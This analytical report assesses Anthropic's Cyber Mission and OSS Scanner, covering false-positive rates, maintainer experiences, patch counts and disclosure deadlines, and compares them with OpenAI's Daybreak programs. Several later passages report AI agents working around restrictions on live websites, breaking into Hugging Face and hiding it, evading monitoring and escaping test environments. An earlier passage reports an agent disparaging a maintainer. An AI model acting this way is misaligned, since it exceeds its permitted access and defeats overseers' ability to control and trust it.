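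Anthropic also thinks the models have become good enough for maintainers to use their reports directly. It reports in its launch post that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym's main task, a model gets the unpatched code of a real open-source project and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw.

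A model needs that skill to write a reproducer, so the improvement is relevant to OSS Scanner. But a scanner has to find flaws that nobody has described to it, which is harder. A high CyberGym score does not mean that a scan will find 85% of the flaws in a project. The test's main score also does not measure how often a model raises a false alarm about sound code, which is what maintainers most need to know when deciding whether to enroll.

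### The pilot

In Anthropic's pilot, penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, checked an early version of the scanner for false alarms. They reviewed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's standard for its reviewed reports, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 1 was invalid.

Although no person had filtered the reports, 99% of the findings were real, and 88% were both real and new enough to report. The share of real findings was higher than the 91% in Anthropic's May sample, though the two samples may not be comparable.

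Neither Pogorelec nor KIberblick reports how Anthropic picked the 97 findings for the pilot. If it picked them at random, the low false-alarm rate should roughly hold for other serious findings from that version, although with a sample this small the true rate could still be 5%. If it picked findings that looked promising, the true rate could be much higher.

According to KIberblick, the testers were the people who normally check Anthropic's reports. They knew the standard well, but they work on Anthropic's behalf. The test would be stronger if the maintainers of the 48 projects judged the same findings, since they know their threat models and have no reason to favor the scanner.

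KIberblick also points out that the pilot covered only the two highest severity levels. Enrolled projects may get medium and low findings too, and nobody has published how many there are or how often they are right. Checking them could take much of a maintainer's time. The testers judged 97 findings across 48 projects, only about two per project, so the pilot shows little about what it is like to receive dozens at once.

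On its public dashboard for reviewed reports, Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix as true positives, or real flaws. By that definition, the pilot was well above the company's 90% forecast for OSS Scanner, but it fell slightly short if only new, reportable flaws count. The second figure better reflects how much of maintainers' reading is useful, because they have to read a duplicate before they can recognize it.

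The security company VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's reported 91.4% true-positive rate for reviewed findings, because the public record contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. The rate includes duplicates, so they alone do not contradict it. But VulnCheck's surprise is understandable, since many readers would take "true positive" to mean a new flaw that needs fixing.

### What maintainers found

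According to KIberblick, Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices and other systems, said that all but two of the 74 reports the project received were valid. This is in some ways better evidence than the pilot because the maintainers were judging their own code. Five of the 74 became CVEs, entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The others may have been minor, or several may have described the same problem. wolfSSL's developers had to work through about 15 reports for each CVE.

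Results have been more mixed for curl, a data transfer tool used in phones, cars and televisions. In May, before OSS Scanner existed, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that a report from Mythos's examination of the code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours reviewing them, curl's security team agreed with one. Three were false positives that pointed to shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and the last was a bug with no effect on security, according to VulnCheck's account.

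By October, Stenberg was crediting the scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". Curl has more than 20 billion installations, so that discovery could justify many hours spent on false alarms. The discovery does not show how curl's false-alarm rate had changed since May.

Arapov said AI reports from about 18 months earlier had been "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. These are credible judges because they have dealt with bad reports for years. But at least some of the praise comes from Anthropic's launch material, and companies tend to quote satisfied users. All three projects also have experienced security developers, and a maintainer who seldom handles security reports might take much longer to recognize the two bad ones among 74.

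### The dispute over unreviewed reports

Many open-source volunteers were tired of AI-generated contributions before OSS Scanner appeared. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes a February case in which Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the popular Python tool Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent because the project did not accept contributions from agents. The agent then allegedly published a blog post disparaging him, and apologized the next day.

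OSS Scanner avoids the worst of this because maintainers have to ask for the reports and can stop them. Anthropic says some maintainers requested unreviewed findings before the service existed and received nearly 5,000 of them. It also intends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports.

KIberblick accepts that nobody has to take part, but argues that Anthropic has moved the bottleneck of checking reports to the maintainers, who also have to write the fixes. Careful maintainers would do some of this checking anyway, since they confirm even a reviewed report before changing any code. But they would now also have to check the findings that Anthropic's reviewers would have thrown out. If the pilot's results hold, that is about one serious report in eight, mostly duplicates. A team with paid staff can handle that easily, but someone who works on a project for two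 hours on a Sunday might spend all of that time on it.

KIberblick also objects that the service favors projects such as PostgreSQL, a widely used database, over a library that many other projects depend on but two people maintain after work. The objection is fair, but scanning well-staffed projects is still useful because a flaw in OpenSSL or curl can affect far more people than one in most small libraries. It could also help small projects if Anthropic's reviewers used the time they saved to check findings for projects that cannot check their own.

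The terms of the service put the risk of mistakes on the project, whose maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch before they change anything. Anthropic warns in the terms that its patches may be incomplete or may "impair or break functionality". KIberblick and Constantin both report that Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. If a faulty patch takes down a company's website, the maintainer who accepted it could recover little from Anthropic. Such limits are common for free services, and most open-source licenses also disclaim responsibility for faults in the software. The cap is still a reason for maintainers to be careful with a patch that looks finished.

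The confidentiality rule could cause more trouble in daily work. Maintainers have to keep each report secret until they fix the flaw. That protects users from attackers, but many open-source projects discuss their code in public and rely on whoever volunteers. A maintainer who doesn't understand a report can't ask about it on the project's mailing list.

KIberblick's last objection is that an unreviewed finding has no deadline and nobody to follow it up. A real flaw can sit unread in a maintainer's inbox while the software's users know nothing about it. Pausing the service stops new reports but does not help with those already received. Anthropic's policy for reviewed reports is to try to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many. It could offer the same to enrolled projects, for instance by first sending the five most serious findings and holding the rest until the maintainers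 ask for more.

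## How many reported flaws get fixed

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited these figures on November 30. The figures are the best public measure of the gap between finding and fixing flaws that led Anthropic to start the Cyber Mission.

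### Two routes to a maintainer

The count on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard starts with candidate findings. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude has produced. Candidates can therefore include wrong guesses as well as demonstrated crashes.

Some candidates go to one of six outside security firms for triage. The firm tries to reproduce the flaw and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic prioritizes candidates that look serious.

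Anthropic reports other candidates directly to the maintainer, sometimes at the maintainer's request, without this outside check.

### The count of November 2, 2026

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after triage | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
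| Reported directly | 3,225 | No outside review |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The largest drop comes at the first step, as five out of six candidates have not been reviewed by an outside firm. A second backlog has formed after review, where the firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after triage. Anthropic says it has not reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

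That may not account for all 4,147. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 193 entries were waiting to go to maintainers. Either Anthropic had not yet entered most of the confirmed findings, or it does not plan to report them, perhaps because they repeat known issues.

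Anthropic's count of direct reports has fallen since October, when it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings. Anthropic later discovered that many of its reports described the same bugs as its other reports, and it stopped counting the duplicates. The ledger now lists 1,654 entries as duplicates, which would explain most of the drop. If so, roughly a third of the direct reports covered bugs that Anthropic had reported separately.

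"Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer responded. Anthropic counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied, and it gives one patch total that combines flaws a firm has checked with flaws reported unreviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether maintainers fix a larger share of the checked flaws. Knowing this would help show whether sending more unreviewed reports is a good idea.

### Discovery and review since May

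| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | About 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Not reviewed | About 21,100 | 21,145 | 31,590 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The August review figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gives 1,726 confirmed findings for May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the confirmation rate at 90.8%, which implies about 1,900 reviews.

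Over the summer, reviewers kept up with the models, so the number of unreviewed candidates barely changed. The backlog then grew by more than 10,000 in ten weeks. Most of that growth came after Anthropic compiled the figures for its October 8 launch. At that point it had more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By November 2 it had added almost 9,000 candidates and fewer than 400 reviews.

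The reviewers had also slowed down, from about 32 findings a day between May and August to about 20 between August and November. Anthropic may have put less effort into review once it had a service that did not need review. Scans for that service may also have produced some of the new candidates, but Anthropic does not list them separately.

By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew that 97 of them, or 6%, had been patched. By November, the share with a known patch had doubled, but the number without one had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

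The share of flaws patched rose partly because 1,654 duplicates were removed from the total. If they had all been kept, the November share would have been about 9%. Anthropic recorded about 24 patches a week between May and August and about 21 a week after that. At the later rate, patching the other 4,458 flaws would take about four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

### What "confirmed" means

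The 94.2% rate applies only to candidates that a firm reviewed. Anthropic favored serious-looking candidates for review, so the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. The rate also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that some verdicts may be wrong and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The rise in the rate since August is hard to interpret. In August, the firms had reviewed 432 findings without confirming them. By November, after 1,368 more reviews, the number of findings reviewed but not confirmed had fallen to 367. More reviews could not have lowered that number, so the firms must have changed some verdicts or Anthropic must have changed what it counts. Anthropic's list of changes between updates includes neither change.

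Curl's experience shows how much the count depends on the definition of a vulnerability. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a batch of 45 alleged vulnerabilities that the project received on November 5. The maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems, but considered only five of them vulnerabilities and the other 36 ordinary bugs. Three reports did not describe a bug at all. The last one had the problem backward, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

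Of the reports, 91% pointed to something worth fixing and 11% to a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, which widened the gap. VulnCheck cited an earlier, partial count of the same batch as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate. The batch is not a direct test of that rate, because no outside firm had reviewed it and Claude had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity. The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability is probably clearer for the serious findings that the firms usually see.

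Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. The outside firms gave 88% of 1,868 findings on the ledger the same rating as Claude. They agreed that 96% of the findings Claude rated high or critical belonged in one of those two categories. In Anthropic's May sample, the equivalent figure was 62%. The ledger contains findings that Anthropic chose to report, so it probably leaves out many that the firms downgraded.

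Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic points out that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not see. The maintainers' ratings matter most for repairs, because a volunteer who considers a flaw minor has less reason to fix it soon.

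### What the patch count leaves out

The true number of patches may be higher than 629. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and in May Anthropic said it had to search for such fixes with Claude. Anthropic also counts only patches that appear after it has sent a report. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic, so those fixes did not result from its reports.

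VulnCheck uses a much lower figure, the 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. The ledger has shown fewer fixes than the dashboard since at least August, when the counts were 202 and 421. Anthropic's definitions do not explain the difference. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete, although a CVE does not prove that a patch exists.

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the vulnerabilities found, although Poireault reports less than 0.5%. Using the dashboard's patch count raises the share to 1.7%. Most of these "vulnerabilities" are candidates that nobody has checked, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. The 12% share is a fairer measure of what happens after a report arrives, while the 1.7% share also reflects delays at Anthropic.

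Even a complete count of patches would not show how much safer people are. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and notes that users may not have installed it. Some unpatched flaws may also pose little danger. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, though others may have been exploited undetected.

The dashboard provides only limited evidence about the power and water systems that the Mission also covers. It tracks open-source code, and industrial equipment takes longer to patch. For example, Claude found a flaw that Anthropic lists as high severity in open62541, a project on the list that manufacturers can build into industrial machines so that the machines can exchange data. Anthropic can count the flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if every machine that contains the software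 is still running the old version.

### Why so few flaws have patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were still recent, some fixes were hard to detect, and maintainers had too much work. The first reason has become weaker, because by November all 1,596 flaws reported before May 22 were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch. Some of the unpatched ones were probably duplicates or bugs that maintainers had decided not to fix.

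Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average could include only bugs that maintainers had already patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it left out the slow cases.

The evidence that maintainers are overworked is stronger. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all produced with some help from AI. The false reports of earlier years had nearly disappeared, but accurate reports create more work because a responsible maintainer cannot dismiss them. Each report was hundreds of lines long, often with repetition. The patches with the November batch were sometimes almost right, but more often someone at curl had to work through the report and write the fix.

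Curl's maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks. They are experienced, and some sell support to customers who expect secure releases. A similar batch could occupy a lone volunteer for months. Anthropic could learn more about this difference by publishing patch rates for projects with and without paid staff.

Organizations also fix more flaws when they have staff to assign to the work. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, almost 30 times the number of known open-source patches, though the two totals may cover very different kinds of problems.

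Deadlines have put less pressure on maintainers than Anthropic's written policy suggests. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged on November 16 that some serious flaws were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. It gave those maintainers another 30 days before it would publish the reports. From January 2027, the limit for newly reported flaws will drop to 30 or 45 days, and Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30.

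Anthropic argues for the shorter limits on the grounds that a second model is increasingly likely to find the same bug, so keeping a flaw private for three months may protect users less than it used to. But volunteers have no more hours to write patches under a shorter deadline, and if a patch is late, attackers can learn of the flaw from its publication before users can fix it. Anthropic promises to allow more time for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

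Unreviewed findings will still have no deadline. Direct reports made up 63% of the November total, so if that proportion holds, most of the flaws Anthropic reports in 2027 could remain unpatched without any deadline being missed.

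## How the Cyber Mission was received and how it compares with rival programs

Maintainers such as Daniel Stenberg could judge OSS Scanner by the reports it sent them. Outsiders have nothing comparable to examine for the CIDP, because its work happens inside partner companies and their customers' plants. The first articles about the program mostly repeated Anthropic's description. Outside experts have been more critical of a related effort, an industry letter that Anthropic signed six weeks before the launch.

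### Reactions to the launch

Sabin got the story from Anthropic before anyone else but still questioned who would pay for the computing and how partners would test their fixes. Constantin repeated both questions and put Anthropic's $1,000 liability limit for OSS Scanner at the top of the article. Johnson mainly reported Anthropic's account. Neither Sabin nor Johnson quoted an operator, public official, investor or OT specialist from outside the program. Both wrote on launch day, so the omission is weak evidence of what those people think, and critics may have spoken up elsewhere since.

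The statements from Hitachi and Nozomi Networks are publicity. Both companies confirmed that they joined the program, but neither reported a result from it.

OSS Scanner drew more independent judgment, both from maintainers who had handled its reports and from KIberblick, which objected to the extra checking maintainers would have to do. The OT specialists Alspach interviewed in November gave advice for any such program but did not evaluate this one.

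The CIDP addresses one earlier complaint. In April, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* said that infrastructure security companies seemed to have little role in the first release of Mythos Preview, and that some were clamoring for access. Three of them, Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber, are now founding partners.

Investors reacted to Mythos months before the Mission launched. In April, Fortune (2026) wrote that news of the model had rattled the cybersecurity industry, and pointed to the shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, among others. Both companies have since become founding partners, so they may benefit from Anthropic's models as well as compete with them. Sabin and Johnson mentioned no market reaction to the October launch.

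### The August 27 open letter

On August 27, more than 100 organizations warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed. By early September, OpenAI counted more than 150 signatories.

The text, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, did not commit its signatories to anything, but it lists things that companies developing the most advanced AI should do. Anthropic endorsed that list before it launched the Mission, so it is a fair standard to apply.

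The signatories wanted AI companies to provide responsible access to their models, especially for infrastructure defenders with few resources. The Mission does part of this. CIDP partners get the models, and enrolled open-source projects get scan results. But a small utility gets little unless it hires a partner, uses a partner's product or belongs to the program for state and local governments.

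They also asked for "significant funding". Anthropic has not said how much money it will put into the Mission, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meets that request. The $35 million fund for open-source security does not resolve the question, because Anthropic announced it six days before the letter.

The Mission comes closest to the letter's requests on hands-on support, because Anthropic is sending engineers, though perhaps only to the partners' offices. The signatories also asked for training. Anthropic trains participants in its government program every week, but neither Sabin nor Johnson mentions training for the operators the CIDP serves.

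Several requests concern control of the AI itself. The signatories wanted AI companies to build observability tools, which show what a system is doing, and to share good methods for continuous monitoring. They also wanted every AI agent to have a traceable identity and someone accountable for what it does. Staff could then tell, for example, whether an agent or a technician changed a pump controller's settings. The launch reports describe nothing in the Mission that meets these requests. Nozomi Networks' monitoring could help, but it existed before the Mission.

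The next request was for investment in authorized testing, private disclosure and verified fixes. OSS Scanner provides the first two but leaves maintainers to verify the fixes. In the CIDP, verification depends on the partners, whose testing methods are not public.

Finally, the signatories asked AI companies to share tools, threat assessments and playbooks, which are written procedures for common tasks. Anthropic gives threat research to CIDP partners and publishes some. The page for its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, lists a study of the spread of advanced cyber abilities and of GLM-5.3, another developer's model. Participants in the government program get written procedures. A playbook from the CIDP would be more useful to utilities that no partner serves, but Anthropic has not promised to publish one.

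The Mission comes closest to the letter's recommendations in helping people find and report flaws, and falls furthest short in making AI agents easier to supervise.

The letter also asks security companies to measure how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. These are better measures of success than the number of flaws found. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks endorsed them by signing the letter, and could report the figures for their CIDP customers without naming any utilities.

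### What experts said about the letter

The letter's critics spoke before the Cyber Mission existed, but several of their objections apply to it. Summer Craze Fowler, an expert who advises IANS Research's clients, said access to frontier models would not help operators without staff who know how to use them. Fowler asked for trained defenders, subsidized defensive tools, and programs that help operators use those tools. The CIDP's engineers and partners partly address the staffing problem by running the model for the utility.

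Wolfgang Goerlich, another IANS expert, counted 116 signatories and noted that "not one hospital or water utility signed." The CIDP's list of founding partners doesn't include any hospitals or water utilities either.

The main complaint in CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, an article on the letter, was about money. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from security do not give some services free to towns that cannot afford them. OSS Scanner provides free services to open-source projects, but Anthropic has not said whether any town will get the CIDP's help free.

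Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, thought the letter had a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". He wanted the signatories to risk their own money, and wanted governments to pay for basic precautions, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet and keeping backups, before they bought AI. A utility could use the CIDP to find exposed controllers, but it can also start that work without Claude.

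While others objected, Paladin Capital Group (2026) applauded the call for collective action. However, it invests in AI and cybersecurity, so it could profit if organizations follow the letter's advice.

### OpenAI's programs

A week after the letter, OpenAI announced a much larger cybersecurity commitment than any Anthropic has published. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidized access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. Daybreak is OpenAI's program for giving vetted defenders advanced AI.

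| | Anthropic's Cyber Mission | OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Companies that protect industrial systems; established open-source projects | Utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers |
| What they get | Models, on-site engineers and threat research for companies; scans for projects | Models, training and technical support |
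| Who pays | Unclear for the CIDP; Anthropic for the scans | OpenAI subsidizes it; the user's share is unclear |
| Budget | None published | $1 billion |
| Timetable | None published | OpenAI wants participants to use the money within six months |

The main difference for a water utility is that it can apply directly to OpenAI, even if it cannot afford a consultant. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that an application does not guarantee funding, access to a model, or any particular timeline.

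OpenAI is running a pilot to train government and water-system defenders with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat intelligence with thousands of public bodies. The center already works with small public utilities, while the CIDP's partners mostly serve operators that can pay them. OpenAI also met utility companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia in the week of the announcement. These companies serve more than half of the US population, so they probably included some of the largest.

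Like Anthropic, OpenAI reaches many defenders through security companies, and its partners have put its models into more than 35 products and services. OpenAI also gives defenders direct access, while the CIDP, as Sabin describes it, works only through security companies. That approach suits operators that have nobody to run a model.

The value of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is also uncertain. It is not a grant, and OpenAI has not said how it is split between model access, training and other support. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, providing it will cost the company less than the stated amount, and the same applies to Anthropic's credits. Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity commitments, including Project Glasswing, total at most $154 million in credits and donations, less than a sixth of OpenAI's figure. That total excludes the CIDP, whose spending is not yet known.

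To use up $1 billion in six months, participants would need to use about $38 million worth of help a week. Outsiders could check this target in March 2027 if OpenAI published the total, so it is firmer than anything Anthropic has promised for the CIDP. But it measures how much help participants use, not how much safer they become. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that many organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

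Anthropic and OpenAI offer similar programs for vetted professionals. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's ordinary models for common tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for sensitive work such as testing exploits. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program serves much the same purpose, with three levels of access. Trusted Access for Cyber, the OpenAI program that Hitachi planned to use, also gives vetted defenders more capable models, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense*.

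The 2,000 organizations and workspaces OpenAI has approved for Daybreak include defense organizations and law enforcement, while Anthropic takes particular care with applicants that mainly serve such customers. OpenAI has also expanded abroad quickly, offering Daybreak to Ukraine's government on September 23 to help protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on the energy sector.

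The companies also compete on price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced on September 10 that US governments at every level would pay no license fee and half the usual price for usage. Anthropic's 40% discount came about seven weeks later. This competition helps towns that were already going to buy one of the products.

Anthropic publishes more about results than OpenAI, including the unflattering patch count on its dashboard. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion, it gave the number of approved organizations but not the number of flaws found or fixed. It had already published the design of its "Defense Factory", a system of AI agents that finds flaws and prepares tested fixes for people to review. OpenAI also reported that its researchers had used Daybreak Red to find two flaws in V8, a program that runs web code. An attacker could combine the two flaws to break out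 of a protective barrier, and Google had fixed one of them. These disclosures are useful, but neither company has published how many flaws its help has removed from working power or water systems.

### The stock offering

Anthropic launched the Mission six weeks before its initial public offering. It sold about $81 billion of stock on November 19, 2026, in the largest such offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company about to go public has an obvious reason to want good publicity and contracts with large institutions.

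In June, around the time Anthropic confidentially filed a draft of its offering papers, ERP Today tied Glasswing to the stock sale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing very large offerings. But Sabin and Johnson did not connect the Cyber Mission to the stock sale, and the timing alone does not show that Anthropic created the mission for investors.

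The best-known criticism of Anthropic before the offering concerned its attempt to build AI that improves itself. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement contrasting that attempt with the company's public emphasis on safety. Readers who accept this criticism may trust Anthropic less in general, but the statement is not evidence about the quality of the Cyber Mission.

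### Claude's unintended actions

On October 9, the day after the launch, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

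The launch-day articles by Sabin and Johnson came out before the disclosure, so they could not have discussed it. No known source says that Anthropic timed either announcement around the other. But an operator deciding whether to use Claude with a control system should read both announcements. A model that works around a restriction on a website might also work around a limit on which equipment it may access. Partners can reduce that danger by examining copies of software on machines that are not connected to the plant.

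OpenAI has the same problem. The Straits Times reported that an OpenAI agent carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide what it had done. On the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion, it released a model that it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring.

Some people did connect such incidents with the companies' warnings about cyberattacks. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) introduced the August letter by describing models that had escaped their test environments. A Chinese report on the Mission's launch, published on Sina Finance, mentioned recent hacks by out-of-control AI agents as background. In CPO Magazine, Jake Williams of IANS Research called the letter a conflict of interest. In Williams' view, the AI companies were saying that AI attacks are inevitable instead of admitting that they had failed to contain their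 own agents. This criticism seems too harsh on the letter's practical advice, much of which would also help against ordinary criminals. But it is a good reason to ask AI companies to control their agents better, which is the part of the letter that the Mission does least about.

### Cuts at CISA

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would normally take the lead in working out how a model like Mythos could help infrastructure operators. By April 2026, Axios reported, the Trump administration had cut the agency's funding and staff and proposed further cuts, and its nominee to run CISA had waited more than a year for Senate approval. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which President Trump had designated a supply-chain risk. Despite the dispute, Anthropic had a discount agreement covering every level of government by late October.

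Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argued that the agency could play "a critical coordinating role" in using Mythos for defense. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that industry meetings are usually a waste of time without staff to turn them into policy and talk to operators about how that policy would work in practice.

The CIDP's working groups could do some of this for their member companies, but they cannot easily replace a public agency, which can advise an operator without selling it anything and bring together companies that are not partners.

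StateScoop mentioned canceled federal support in its coverage of Anthropic's June program for state and local governments, but Sabin and Johnson did not mention the CISA cuts when they covered the Mission. The cuts make outside help more valuable, but that does not mean Anthropic offered help because of them.

### A market for Anthropic and help for defenders

There is a good case that the Mission builds a market for Claude, since partners and governments that come to rely on it may keep paying for it. OpenAI is open about a similar aim and invites security companies to use its models to build "differentiated security offerings". Both companies warn of a danger that their own industry is increasing, and both offer products to help counter it.

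Many defenders also need the help now. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* described a recent attack on US water systems that used what appeared to be an AI-written script. OpenAI responded to attacks on water systems by offering the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. OpenAI says the recipients' teams found and fixed problems while the water kept running. It did not publish how many utilities took part or what they fixed, but a utility under attack has little reason to refuse effective help just because the supplier hopes to win a customer.

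The two views conflict mainly over who gets help and what remains when the free period ends. A company looking for customers will tend to favor large utilities, so help for small ones that will never buy much would be good evidence of a wider purpose. A utility should prefer help that lasts. If a plant uses Claude to find an exposed modem and then disconnects it, the plant stays safer after the credits run out, but if it comes to rely on Claude to check its alarms every night, it will need to keep paying.
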